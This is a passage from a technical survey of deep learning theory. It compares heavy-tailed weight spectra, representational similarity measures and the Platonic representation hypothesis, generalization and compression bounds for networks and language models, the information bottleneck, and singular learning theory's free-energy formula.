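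In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), Martin and Mahoney reported heavy tails in nearly every published architecture they had studied, with about 7,500 matrices in all. In one series of image networks, nearly all the exponents lay between 2 and 5. Smaller exponents went with better generalization in a small network they studied closely. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), their software, WeightWatcher, now interprets an exponent between 2 and 4 as a sign of a well-trained layer, below 2 as a sign of overfitting, and above 4 as a sign of too little training.

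The measurement takes one matrix calculation per layer. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant does not change the exponent α, but it does change a popular variant that multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and sums the results. If two neighbouring layers of a ReLU network have α values of 2 and 4, doubling the first layer and halving the second lowers the total by about 2.8 without changing the network's function.

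The evidence that weight spectra predict model quality is strongest among closely related models. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, note that the earlier results for image networks hold for comparisons within a group. They propose a statistical explanation based on the probability of the data given the network's learned features. Under their assumptions, this probability depends only on the last layer's weights, through the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. The ratio correlated with accuracy in image networks and two families of language models. The theory also implies that a spectrum's tail can be too heavy as well as too light.

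Mahoney co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent test. Its derivation assumes that the last layer fits the training answers exactly, but according to the paper, large language models usually do not reach zero training loss. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) examined a simpler model in which the researchers knew what the network had to learn. Heavy tails were associated with better generalization only when the directions with large eigenvalues lined up with the features that mattered for the task. The exponent α does not measure those directions, so two layers can have the same α even if only one has learned something useful.

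### Changing the run

A correlation can be enough for choosing between finished models, but to improve a run, changing the measured quantity has to change the outcome. One way to test this is to penalize the quantity during training. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that the sum over layers described above fell as test accuracy rose, and used it as a penalty. The penalty constrained the network too much unless it was limited to early training or applied only intermittently, so lowering the sum helps only up to a point.

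Sharpness has been tested more extensively. Sharpness-aware minimization shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. It often improves test accuracy, but the improvement may not be due entirely to lower sharpness. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) found that shifting only the parameters of the normalization layers, about 0.1 per cent of the total, could work better than shifting all of them.

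Batch size is easier to test because engineers set it directly. Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B and doubled the batch size twice during the run, as the measured critical batch size grew. This took 43 per cent fewer steps than training with a small fixed batch and ended with a slightly lower loss, 2.543 against 2.549. Using a large batch from the start took 75 per cent fewer steps than the small batch and ended at 2.551. These losses are so close that the results support raising the batch size in general more than the exact schedule.

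Engineers have mostly adopted measurements that help them choose a single setting. OpenAI's GPT-3 report mentions the gradient noise scale, although fitted laws and direct tests now have better support for language models. The coordinate check is now a standard step in implementing μP. Developers also compare the loss curves of small and large runs, as Bergsma and colleagues did. To find out how well a model generalizes, they still test it on data it has not seen. This usually takes little compute and is more reliable than any measure of sharpness or of the weights.

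## Whether different networks learn the same representations

Theorists make most of their measurements on small networks, but developers want to know about large ones. A result from small networks carries over to large ones only if they share something besides fitting their data. Simon and colleagues therefore find signs of universality very encouraging.

Two networks can compute the same function but have different internal representations. In a linear network, for example, a change in one layer can alter the hidden representation while a change in the next layer cancels the effect on the output.

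### Diffusion models that produce the same picture

Diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from images, show the clearest agreement between the functions that different networks learn. To generate an image, software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time. If no step adds fresh randomness, the result depends only on the network and the starting noise.

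In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10 with different architectures and training methods. They gave each pair the same 10,000 noise samples and used copy-detection software to count close matches. Even the least similar pair matched about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement between convolutional networks and transformers dropped notably when the models filled in missing parts of an image. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) also reported nearly indistinguishable pictures on CIFAR-10, but a looser resemblance between versions of Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model.

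Models trained on the same images might produce similar outputs because they have memorized those images. To test this, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained two networks on sets of faces with no images in common (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023). When each set had up to 100 images, the networks reproduced their own training images. When each set had 100,000, the networks turned the same noise into nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the training images.

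A linear denoiser can explain much of this agreement. It can learn only the average image and the variances and correlations of the pixels. Suppose the images have variance λ along some direction, and the starting noise is z standard deviations from its mean in that direction. If the starting noise is strong, the linear model produces a picture that is z√λ away from the average image in that direction. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same average and variances, so linear models trained on them turn the same starting noise into almost the same picture.

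Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained deep networks on two separate sets of 30,000 faces and found that the linear model predicted much of what the networks generated. The networks agreed much less when the researchers split the images so that the two sets had different averages or variances. But the linear theory greatly underestimated how much deep networks trained on separate sets would differ, and its predictions of which noise samples would cause the most disagreement had a correlation of only 0.33 with the measurements.

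Zhang and colleagues found no such agreement in GANs and VAEs, two older kinds of image generator, and inferred that these do not capture the true distribution of images. Wang and colleagues explain instead that two equally good GANs need not agree, because rotating the noise that enters a GAN changes which noise produces which picture but not the collection of possible pictures. Diffusion models don't have this ambiguity because the data distribution uniquely determines the best denoiser. The agreement between diffusion models is therefore strong evidence that they generalize, but it doesn't show that their hidden layers are alike.

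### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare hidden layers from different networks by looking at how the same n inputs relate to one another in each network. They cannot compare the layers number by number, because the layers may have different widths and their neurons come in no particular order.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a kernel-based measure. For each network, the experimenter subtracts the average representation and computes the inner product between every pair of inputs. This gives two matrices, K and L, and

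CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the matrices are proportional, and rotating either representation does not change it. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is instead the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs.

The measures can disagree completely. Suppose two networks represent each of six words by a single number:

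| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Bus | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

With one number per input, CKA is the squared correlation, which is 0.97 here. But the nearest-neighbour score for k = 1 is 0, because none of the six words has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. For example, the word nearest to "cat" is "dog" in network A and "horse" in network B. For k = 2 the score is 1, because both networks group the animals together and the vehicles together.

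CKA can also be low when nearest neighbours agree. If a third network matches network A except that it puts "train" at 200, every word keeps its nearest neighbour, but the network's CKA with A is 0.38. Large distances dominate CKA, while the neighbour score ignores how large the distances are. The neighbour score also depends heavily on k.

### Vision and language models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used the neighbour score to compare 78 vision models. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more.

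Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on images from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether the images a vision model placed nearest to a given image also had the captions a language model placed nearest to its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it agreed with the vision models. They proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality, which they called the Platonic representation. But the agreement scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement.

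*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size alone can raise similarity scores. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d dimensions, CKA averages about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when n and d are both 1,024. Wider networks can therefore look more alike by chance. The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

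To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images, repeated the whole search for the best match, and found the score τ that about 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded. They then replaced each measured score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s was below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

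Two 2026 papers dispute this conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that CKA differs from the neighbour score both in scale and in using distances. They linked all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models shared. This score also rose with ability after correction, but the trend flattened when they required the link lengths to match as well.

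The tree score partly measures local structure, because a minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. This may partly explain why the tree score and the neighbour score had a correlation of 0.968. The finding about distances is more secure, since it held for both scores.

The small number of images is a more serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis. With 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and many are only loosely related to the original. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images. For k = 10, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Finding the same ten neighbours among millions is much harder, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between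 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. When k stayed at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language models was stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently, much like networks A and B.

Longer captions improved the match between language and vision models only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing details in the captions do not fully explain the limited match. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models. Recent models scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their representations were no closer to those of vision models. On the older benchmarks, which measure text prediction and common sense, higher scores were still partly associated with a closer match.

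Training data can matter more than size. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), researchers trained a text model with 109 million parameters on the text that accompanies 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 on the benchmark Huh and colleagues used, compared with 0.154 for a general language model with 72 billion parameters.

### Why representations might converge

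One explanation is that the data have a common structure. Huh and colleagues considered an idealized learner that makes the inner product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to

ln[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If red and orange occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the value is ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one piece of text. The probabilities are then the same for images and text, and so are the inner products. Real images and captions do not correspond one to one, and the argument does not cover information that only one of them contains. A photograph can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech, for example.

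Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived a specific shape for representations from the statistics of text. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. The eigenvectors of a 12 × 12 matrix with this symmetry are waves around the year. If neighbouring months appear together most often, the strongest waves after the constant one are the two slowest. These place the months on a circle, with month m at coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12). Karkada and colleagues proved results of this kind for word-embedding models, and the predictions matched large language models. This is the best-tested explanation, though it covers particular sets of words rather than whole representations.

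Training may also select one representation from the many that compute the same function. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that two deep linear networks set inside a larger model and trained with stochastic gradient descent learn the same representation up to a rotation in every layer, even when their widths, depths and training data differ. Most solutions with the lowest loss do not have this property, so the noise in training must lead to those that do. The paper lists at least six ways to break the result. One is weight decay, which developers of language models commonly use, and a theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) shows that it breaks the result.

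A third approach uses identifiability theorems, which give conditions under which the data determine the best representation, apart from simple changes such as rotations. Simon and colleagues cite such results for supervised, self-supervised and unsupervised training. The theorems cover more kinds of training than the proof for linear networks, but they assume that the data were generated in a suitable way and that training reaches the global optimum. They therefore describe the representations that networks would eventually converge to, but don't explain why imperfect models should already have partly similar ones.

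### Carrying results from one model to another

There is good evidence that findings about representations carry over between models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of images from the same category. The rankings of similarities between captions were almost identical across the models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A researcher who finds a geometric pattern such as the circle of months in one language model can reasonably expect to find it in another.

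Some interventions also transfer between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identified, for each word, the direction in a model's hidden layer that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on a subset of the words, approximately aligned these directions between models. The researchers then rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to the representation of one image region in a model that handles both images and text. This changed which object the second model reported in that region. The experiment is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it tests how the direction affects the model's output.

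Similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters that had similar representations but differed in their reasoning. Similarity measured by CKA was also higher between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), so a high score can arise without any learning. Untrained models may score high because wide layers of random features give nearly the same similarities between inputs in every network, by the law of large numbers.

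All these comparisons use trained models, so they are weak evidence about the laws of training. Two networks could end with similar representations but have different scaling exponents or need different learning rates. The evidence for hyperparameter transfer comes from separate experiments. The models also have much in common, including transformer designs and training text from the internet, so their agreement may not extend to a network built differently.

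Convergence may even make small networks less useful for understanding large ones. Huh and colleagues found that the most capable vision models had the most similar representations, while the weakest models varied most. If that pattern is general, the small networks used in most theoretical experiments are the least typical, so theorists need to check whether a finding changes with size before applying it to a large model.

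## Comparison with generalization bounds and compression theories

Similar representations do not explain why networks do well on new data. Statistical learning theory, which is older than deep learning, studies that question without looking at representations or the course of training. It aims to guarantee that, for every data distribution in a broad class, a model's error on new data will, with high probability, exceed its training error by at most a stated amount.

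### A guarantee for every distribution

Suppose an engineer picks a classifier before seeing any data and then measures its error on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error differs from the true error by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²), whatever distribution the examples are drawn from. With 50,000 examples, the measured error is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true error with at least 95 per cent probability.

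This argument fails for a trained network, because training selects the network that fits those same examples. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which requires the two errors to be close for every function in the class at once. For a class of M functions, adding up the chances of failure gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(2/δ))/(2n)) for every function in the class.

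For an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters of 32 bits each, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ln M is about 36.6 million and the bound is about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it would hold even for a useless classifier. With one bit per parameter, the bound is still 3.4. Limiting the gap to 10 percentage points with 32-bit parameters would require 1.8 billion images.

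Theorists have finer measures of a class of functions than how many functions it contains. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is how well, on average, the best function in the class can match random labels. Both might be small for real networks, despite the number of parameters, if those networks could represent only fairly simple functions.

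### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) tested this by replacing the labels of training images with random ones while keeping the architectures and training settings the same. The table gives percentage accuracies for two versions of the Inception network trained without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

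| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The network learned random labels for 95.20 per cent of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, which are divided into 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images made of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d components each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 102,000 weights.

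The experiment rules out any explanation that gives the same bound for true and random labels. On random labels the CIFAR-10 gap is about 90 percentage points, so such a bound must be at least 90 and cannot explain the gap of 14 on true labels. This excludes the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of the whole class of networks. It also excludes uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, because it ignores the labels too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that if the class were effectively simple, it would have failed to fit the random labels, and the training error would have been high.

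Explicit regularization, such as weight decay and dropout, is not the main explanation either. With both, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels. But AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay, so regularization sometimes limits memorization.

The experiment does not rule out measures that depend on the trained weights, because a network that has learned to recognize cats may be simpler than one of the same size that has memorized noise.

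### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists therefore built bounds from properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, their distance from their starting values, and the margin by which the correct class outscores the others. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these bounds change with the number of training examples m, using five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits until 99 per cent of the examples had a large margin. Test error fell as m^(−0.43), but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more to fit. With sixteen times as much data, the error would fall to about 30 per cent of its earlier value, while the bounds would rise more than sixfold. The bounds behaved better with batches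 larger than the batch size of 1 used in these runs.

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence itself, with an example simple enough to calculate. Each input has a few components that carry the label y, which is +1 or −1, and D components of pure Gaussian noise, whose squared length is about 32. One gradient step on a linear classifier adds up the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The output, multiplied by the right label, is then positive when the classifier is correct, and has these typical values:

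| | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

Noise contributes 32 to the output on a training example because the classifier has stored that example's noise. On a new example, the stored noise typically changes the output by only about 1 if D is 1,024 times m. The classifier is therefore right on almost all new data, but wrong on every training example when that example's noise is reversed.

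Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Excluding one dataset from every such pair would mean excluding half of all datasets, and the theorem allows at most a quarter. So some classifier with almost no true error has 100 per cent error on a dataset that the bound must cover, which makes the bound almost 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces and that all do well on new data.

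The researchers found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained to distinguish points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on new points kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small bulges around the training points.

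The theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far test error can be above or below training error. It might not apply to a truly one-sided bound, but in the two constructed examples it does apply to existing PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually present as one-sided. The theorem does not rule out that two-sided bounds could succeed with explicit regularization, or show that networks used in practice behave like the two examples.

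### Short descriptions

The main reply is to stop treating all functions alike. Before seeing the data, a theorist assigns every possible network h a prior probability P(h). Networks with a higher prior probability get a larger share of the allowed chance of failure, and the earlier argument then gives

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound now depends on ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability of network h, instead of on the size of the class. A natural prior gives a network a probability of about 2^(−C), where C is the length of its compressed file in bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. A badly chosen prior makes the bound looser but still valid. PAC-Bayes bounds refine this idea by replacing the single network with a probability distribution over networks that perform about equally well. The distribution takes fewer bits to describe because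 the exact weights don't need to be specified.

The bound passes the random-label test. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and no file that reproduces them all can be much shorter. At that length the penalty is 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. On real labels, keeping the penalty to 10 percentage points still requires a file of only about 180 bytes. Researchers have achieved extreme compression by training only a few numbers, which a fixed random matrix turns into changes to all the weights. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a PAC-Bayes bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

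A bound of this kind applies to the compressed network. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with a few parameters and a good bound, but nobody can extend that bound to the original classifier. They concluded that such results do not fully explain why the original generalizes. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that being able to compress a network is itself informative. Both points are fair, but the objection is weaker when compression barely changes the network.

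An engineer who only wants a guarantee can get one more simply from a held-out test set. With 10,000 test images that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 per cent probability that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. Generalization bounds are therefore useful mainly as explanations, and should be judged by whether they reflect what makes networks generalize.

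### Guarantees for language models

Bounds are harder to prove for text because successive tokens are not independent and the loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the right token a probability near zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples and limited the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. But a training set has far fewer documents than tokens, which meant compressing the models so much that the one with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

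In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved a generalization bound that counts every token as a data point. The proof uses mathematics for sequences in which each step depends on the earlier ones. They applied the bound to Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounded to 2 bits per weight, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

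| | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on wrong top guesses (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26 |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99 |

These guarantees are far better than guessing, and better than simple word statistics can give. In a similar test on another dataset, the bound for the small model GPT-2 was 7.6 bits, while the best bound for a model based only on the frequencies of single tokens or pairs was 10.5 bits. But the bounds rank the LLaMA2 models in the wrong order. The largest model fits the text best, but the penalty grows as the square root of the file size, so a model ten times as large has about 3.2 times the penalty. The bounds also cover only new continuations of contexts in the dataset, not new contexts.

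Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, made the largest part of the penalty proportional to the model's information per token instead of its square root. Kolter, who co-wrote the 2019 critique of uniform convergence, is also one of this paper's authors. With N parameters, D tokens, b bits per parameter and a vocabulary of V tokens, the complexity is about c = (N/D)·b·ln 2, and

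new loss ≤ training loss + c ln V + s√c + √(2c) + rounding error,

where s measures how much the loss varies from token to token. For 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, the penalty comes to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats and guessing gives about 11, so the guarantee is meaningful but nearly twice the training loss.

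At fixed precision, the two largest terms don't shrink as models grow. Finzi and colleagues therefore looked for a better estimate of how much information a model contains, and found one in its loss curve. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender compresses each piece of text using the current network's predictions, and both then train on that piece. The total message length is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same text compressed with the final network leaves an estimate of what training has put into the weights:

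information in the model ≲ sum over tokens of (loss when the token arrived − final loss).

If the loss follows a scaling law with data term B/D^β, this comes to β/(1 − β) times the final data term, per token. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would contain about 0.043 nats per token of training text. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, that is about 1.2 bits per parameter, less than half what 3-bit storage would use. The information per token falls as D^(−β), so this version of the bound improves with scale. On the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, this version was still looser than the bound from counting bits. Finzi and colleagues expect it to become the better estimate at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

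The conclusion that the complexity is low depends on the loss curve. They concede that the curve supports this conclusion but does not explain why the complexity is low.

### Wilson's case against the mystery

Wilson, a co-author of all three language-model papers, argues that generalization in deep learning needs no new theory. A polynomial of degree 150 shows the same behavior that seems strange in neural networks if training penalizes its higher powers more heavily. It learns a straight line when the data lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Gaussian processes, a kernel method, reproduce the results on CIFAR-10 with partly randomized labels. Linear models can also show double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as parameters are added. These models all combine a very flexible class of functions with a preference for simple ones, and bounds based on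 a prior describe this combination.

This refutes the claim that overparameterized networks contradict everything statisticians knew. But a neural network's bias toward compressible functions isn't specified explicitly, as the polynomial's bias toward low powers is by its penalty. Wilson calls it an open question why this bias seems to be stronger in larger networks. The bound implies that a network which fits its data and compresses well will generalize, but an engineer can't use it to predict before training whether a given architecture will produce such a network.

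### The information bottleneck

Another compression theory concerns the hidden layers instead of the weights. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured the mutual information between each hidden layer and both the input and the label, which is the number of bits of information the layer's values give about each. In small networks with tanh activations, both quantities rose early in training. Information about the input then fell slowly while information about the label stayed high. They proposed that the noise of stochastic gradient descent causes this decrease, and that networks generalize because they discard irrelevant details of the input.

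Saxe and a different group of colleagues challenged all of this in 2018. A hidden layer with continuous values usually determines its input exactly, so the information measurement depends on sorting its values into bins. Consider one neuron with output tanh(wx), eight equally likely inputs (±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4), and bins of width 0.1. With w = 0.01, the outputs fall into two bins, which gives 1 bit. With w = 0.3, they fall into eight bins, which gives 3 bits. With w = 3, they all lie near −1 or +1 and fall into two bins, which gives 1 bit again. The measured information rises and then falls as the weight grows, even though each input always produces a different output.

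A ReLU neuron's output does not flatten out for large positive inputs, and Saxe and colleagues mostly saw no compression phase in ReLU networks, which generalized anyway. Where compression did occur, it also appeared under full-batch gradient descent, so noise was not the cause. In linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly, compression and good generalization could each occur without the other. The experiments did not rule out a weaker version of the idea. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks could discard information about that part even while their total information about the input grew.

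The two-phase account is therefore not a general law of training. Current compression theories, such as that of Finzi and colleagues, mostly measure information in the weights, which can be given a definite value using file sizes and loss curves. Simon and colleagues also point to newer versions of these theories that account for the computation needed to extract the information.

### One model, four approaches

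The programmes are easiest to compare on a single task, such as finding the test loss of a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Prediction | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence over all weight settings, by document | None | Vacuous | Independent documents |
| Compression bound, by token | Gap should shrink with scale | About 1.8 nats above the training loss, for a rounded and smoothed model | A prior fixed in advance; training contexts only |
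| Information bottleneck | Hidden layers discard irrelevant details | None | A meaningful way to measure information |
| Learning mechanics, using a fitted scaling law | About 1.97 nats | None | The trend in smaller runs continues |

The scaling law is much more precise, and a developer can use it before training the large model. The compression bound requires the finished model's training loss, but it would still hold if the trend broke unexpectedly, because the measured loss would reflect the break. Other predictions in learning mechanics, such as the test error of kernel regression, are derived from a model instead of fitted, but they are averages for a particular data distribution and do not bound the worst-case error.

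### Whether both alternatives lead back to training

Simon and colleagues accept that deep learning prefers simple functions, and think some account of learning as compression will probably hold. They argue that both views leave open how architecture, data and training produce this preference, so both lead to the study of training.

Wilson's paper contains the best evidence against this. It cites experiments in which full-batch gradient descent did nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent, and others in which researchers drew random weights until the training loss was low. The randomly drawn networks could generalize about as well as trained ones. Wilson explains this by arguing that simple solutions occupy far more of the space of weights than bad ones, so almost any method that finds a low loss will find a good solution. If so, studying the space of solutions matters more than studying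 the path of training.

However, random guessing is hopeless for a large network, and Wilson agrees that an optimizer's preferences can improve generalization. In the student-teacher experiments of Chizat and colleagues, changing only the size of the initial weights made training lazier and raised the test loss. The starting point and path of training can therefore matter even when the architecture and data stay the same. Simon and colleagues are right that the alternatives leave a gap, but they define the study of training to include the architecture and the data, so almost any explanation would count as filling it.

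Finzi and colleagues' work gives a concrete example of a narrower version of the claim. They estimate a model's complexity from its loss curve, which researchers in learning mechanics are trying to derive. A theory that predicted the whole curve from the statistics of text would also predict how much information the model absorbs, so researchers could calculate the compression bound before training.

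## Comparison with singular learning theory and mechanistic interpretability

The area under the loss curve gives one estimate of how much a network has learned from its data, whereas singular learning theory estimates complexity from the shape of the loss surface around the trained weights. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian models, and researchers with backgrounds in mechanistic interpretability now apply it to neural networks. Singular learning theory and mechanistic interpretability both examine individual trained networks more closely than learning mechanics does.

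### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner never settles on a single list of weights w. It starts with a prior probability for every setting and, after n examples, multiplies that probability by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples in nats. After 1,000 examples, a setting whose loss is 0.01 lower than a rival's has gained on it by a factor of about 22,000. Adding up these products over a region of weight space gives the region's total weight Z. Its free energy is F = −ln Z, so the learner favours the region where F is lowest. For large n, Watanabe's formula is

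F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

Here L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is the region's learning coefficient. Earlier, λ stood for eigenvalues and weight decay.

The second term comes from the volume of settings with near-lowest loss. When n is large, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest contribute much to Z. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem that the volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. Setting ε = 1/n gives Z ≈ e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), and taking −ln gives the formula.

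The learner therefore balances accuracy against complexity, and accuracy matters more as the amount of data grows. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another's but a learning coefficient 100 lower. The simpler solution has the lower free energy until n reaches about 1.4 million, after which the more accurate one does. Singular learning theorists call such a switch a phase transition and hope to explain the stages of training as a series of them. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower learning coefficient has the lower free energy, as *Patterning* (2026) points out.

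The formula also gives the loss on new data, because one more example raises F by the learner's loss on that example, which is about L + λ/n. If λ is fixed, doubling the data would halve the excess loss, λ/n. In the refitted Chinchilla law, however, doubling the data lowers the data term by only 22 per cent. Either the favoured solution keeps getting more complex as data accumulate, or language models are far from the limit that the formula describes.

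### Why λ can be small

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the parameter settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Statisticians call a model regular when its loss rises quadratically in every direction, as it does here. For a regular model with d parameters, the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2.

Now take the loss w₁²w₂². It arises in a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ when the right answer is always zero. The loss vanishes if either weight is zero, so the best solutions form a cross instead of a point. For a given w₁, the loss stays below ε as long as |w₂| is less than √ε/|w₁|. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, adding this up over w₁ gives the share of settings with a loss below ε:

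√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

| ε | Share of settings, loss w₁² + w₂² | Share of settings, loss w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The power of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2, half the value for a regular model with two parameters. The logarithm slows the decline only slightly. For a chain of 100 weights multiplied together, again with a target of zero, λ is still 1/2, whereas a regular model with 100 parameters has λ = 50. A direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power adds 1/4 to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

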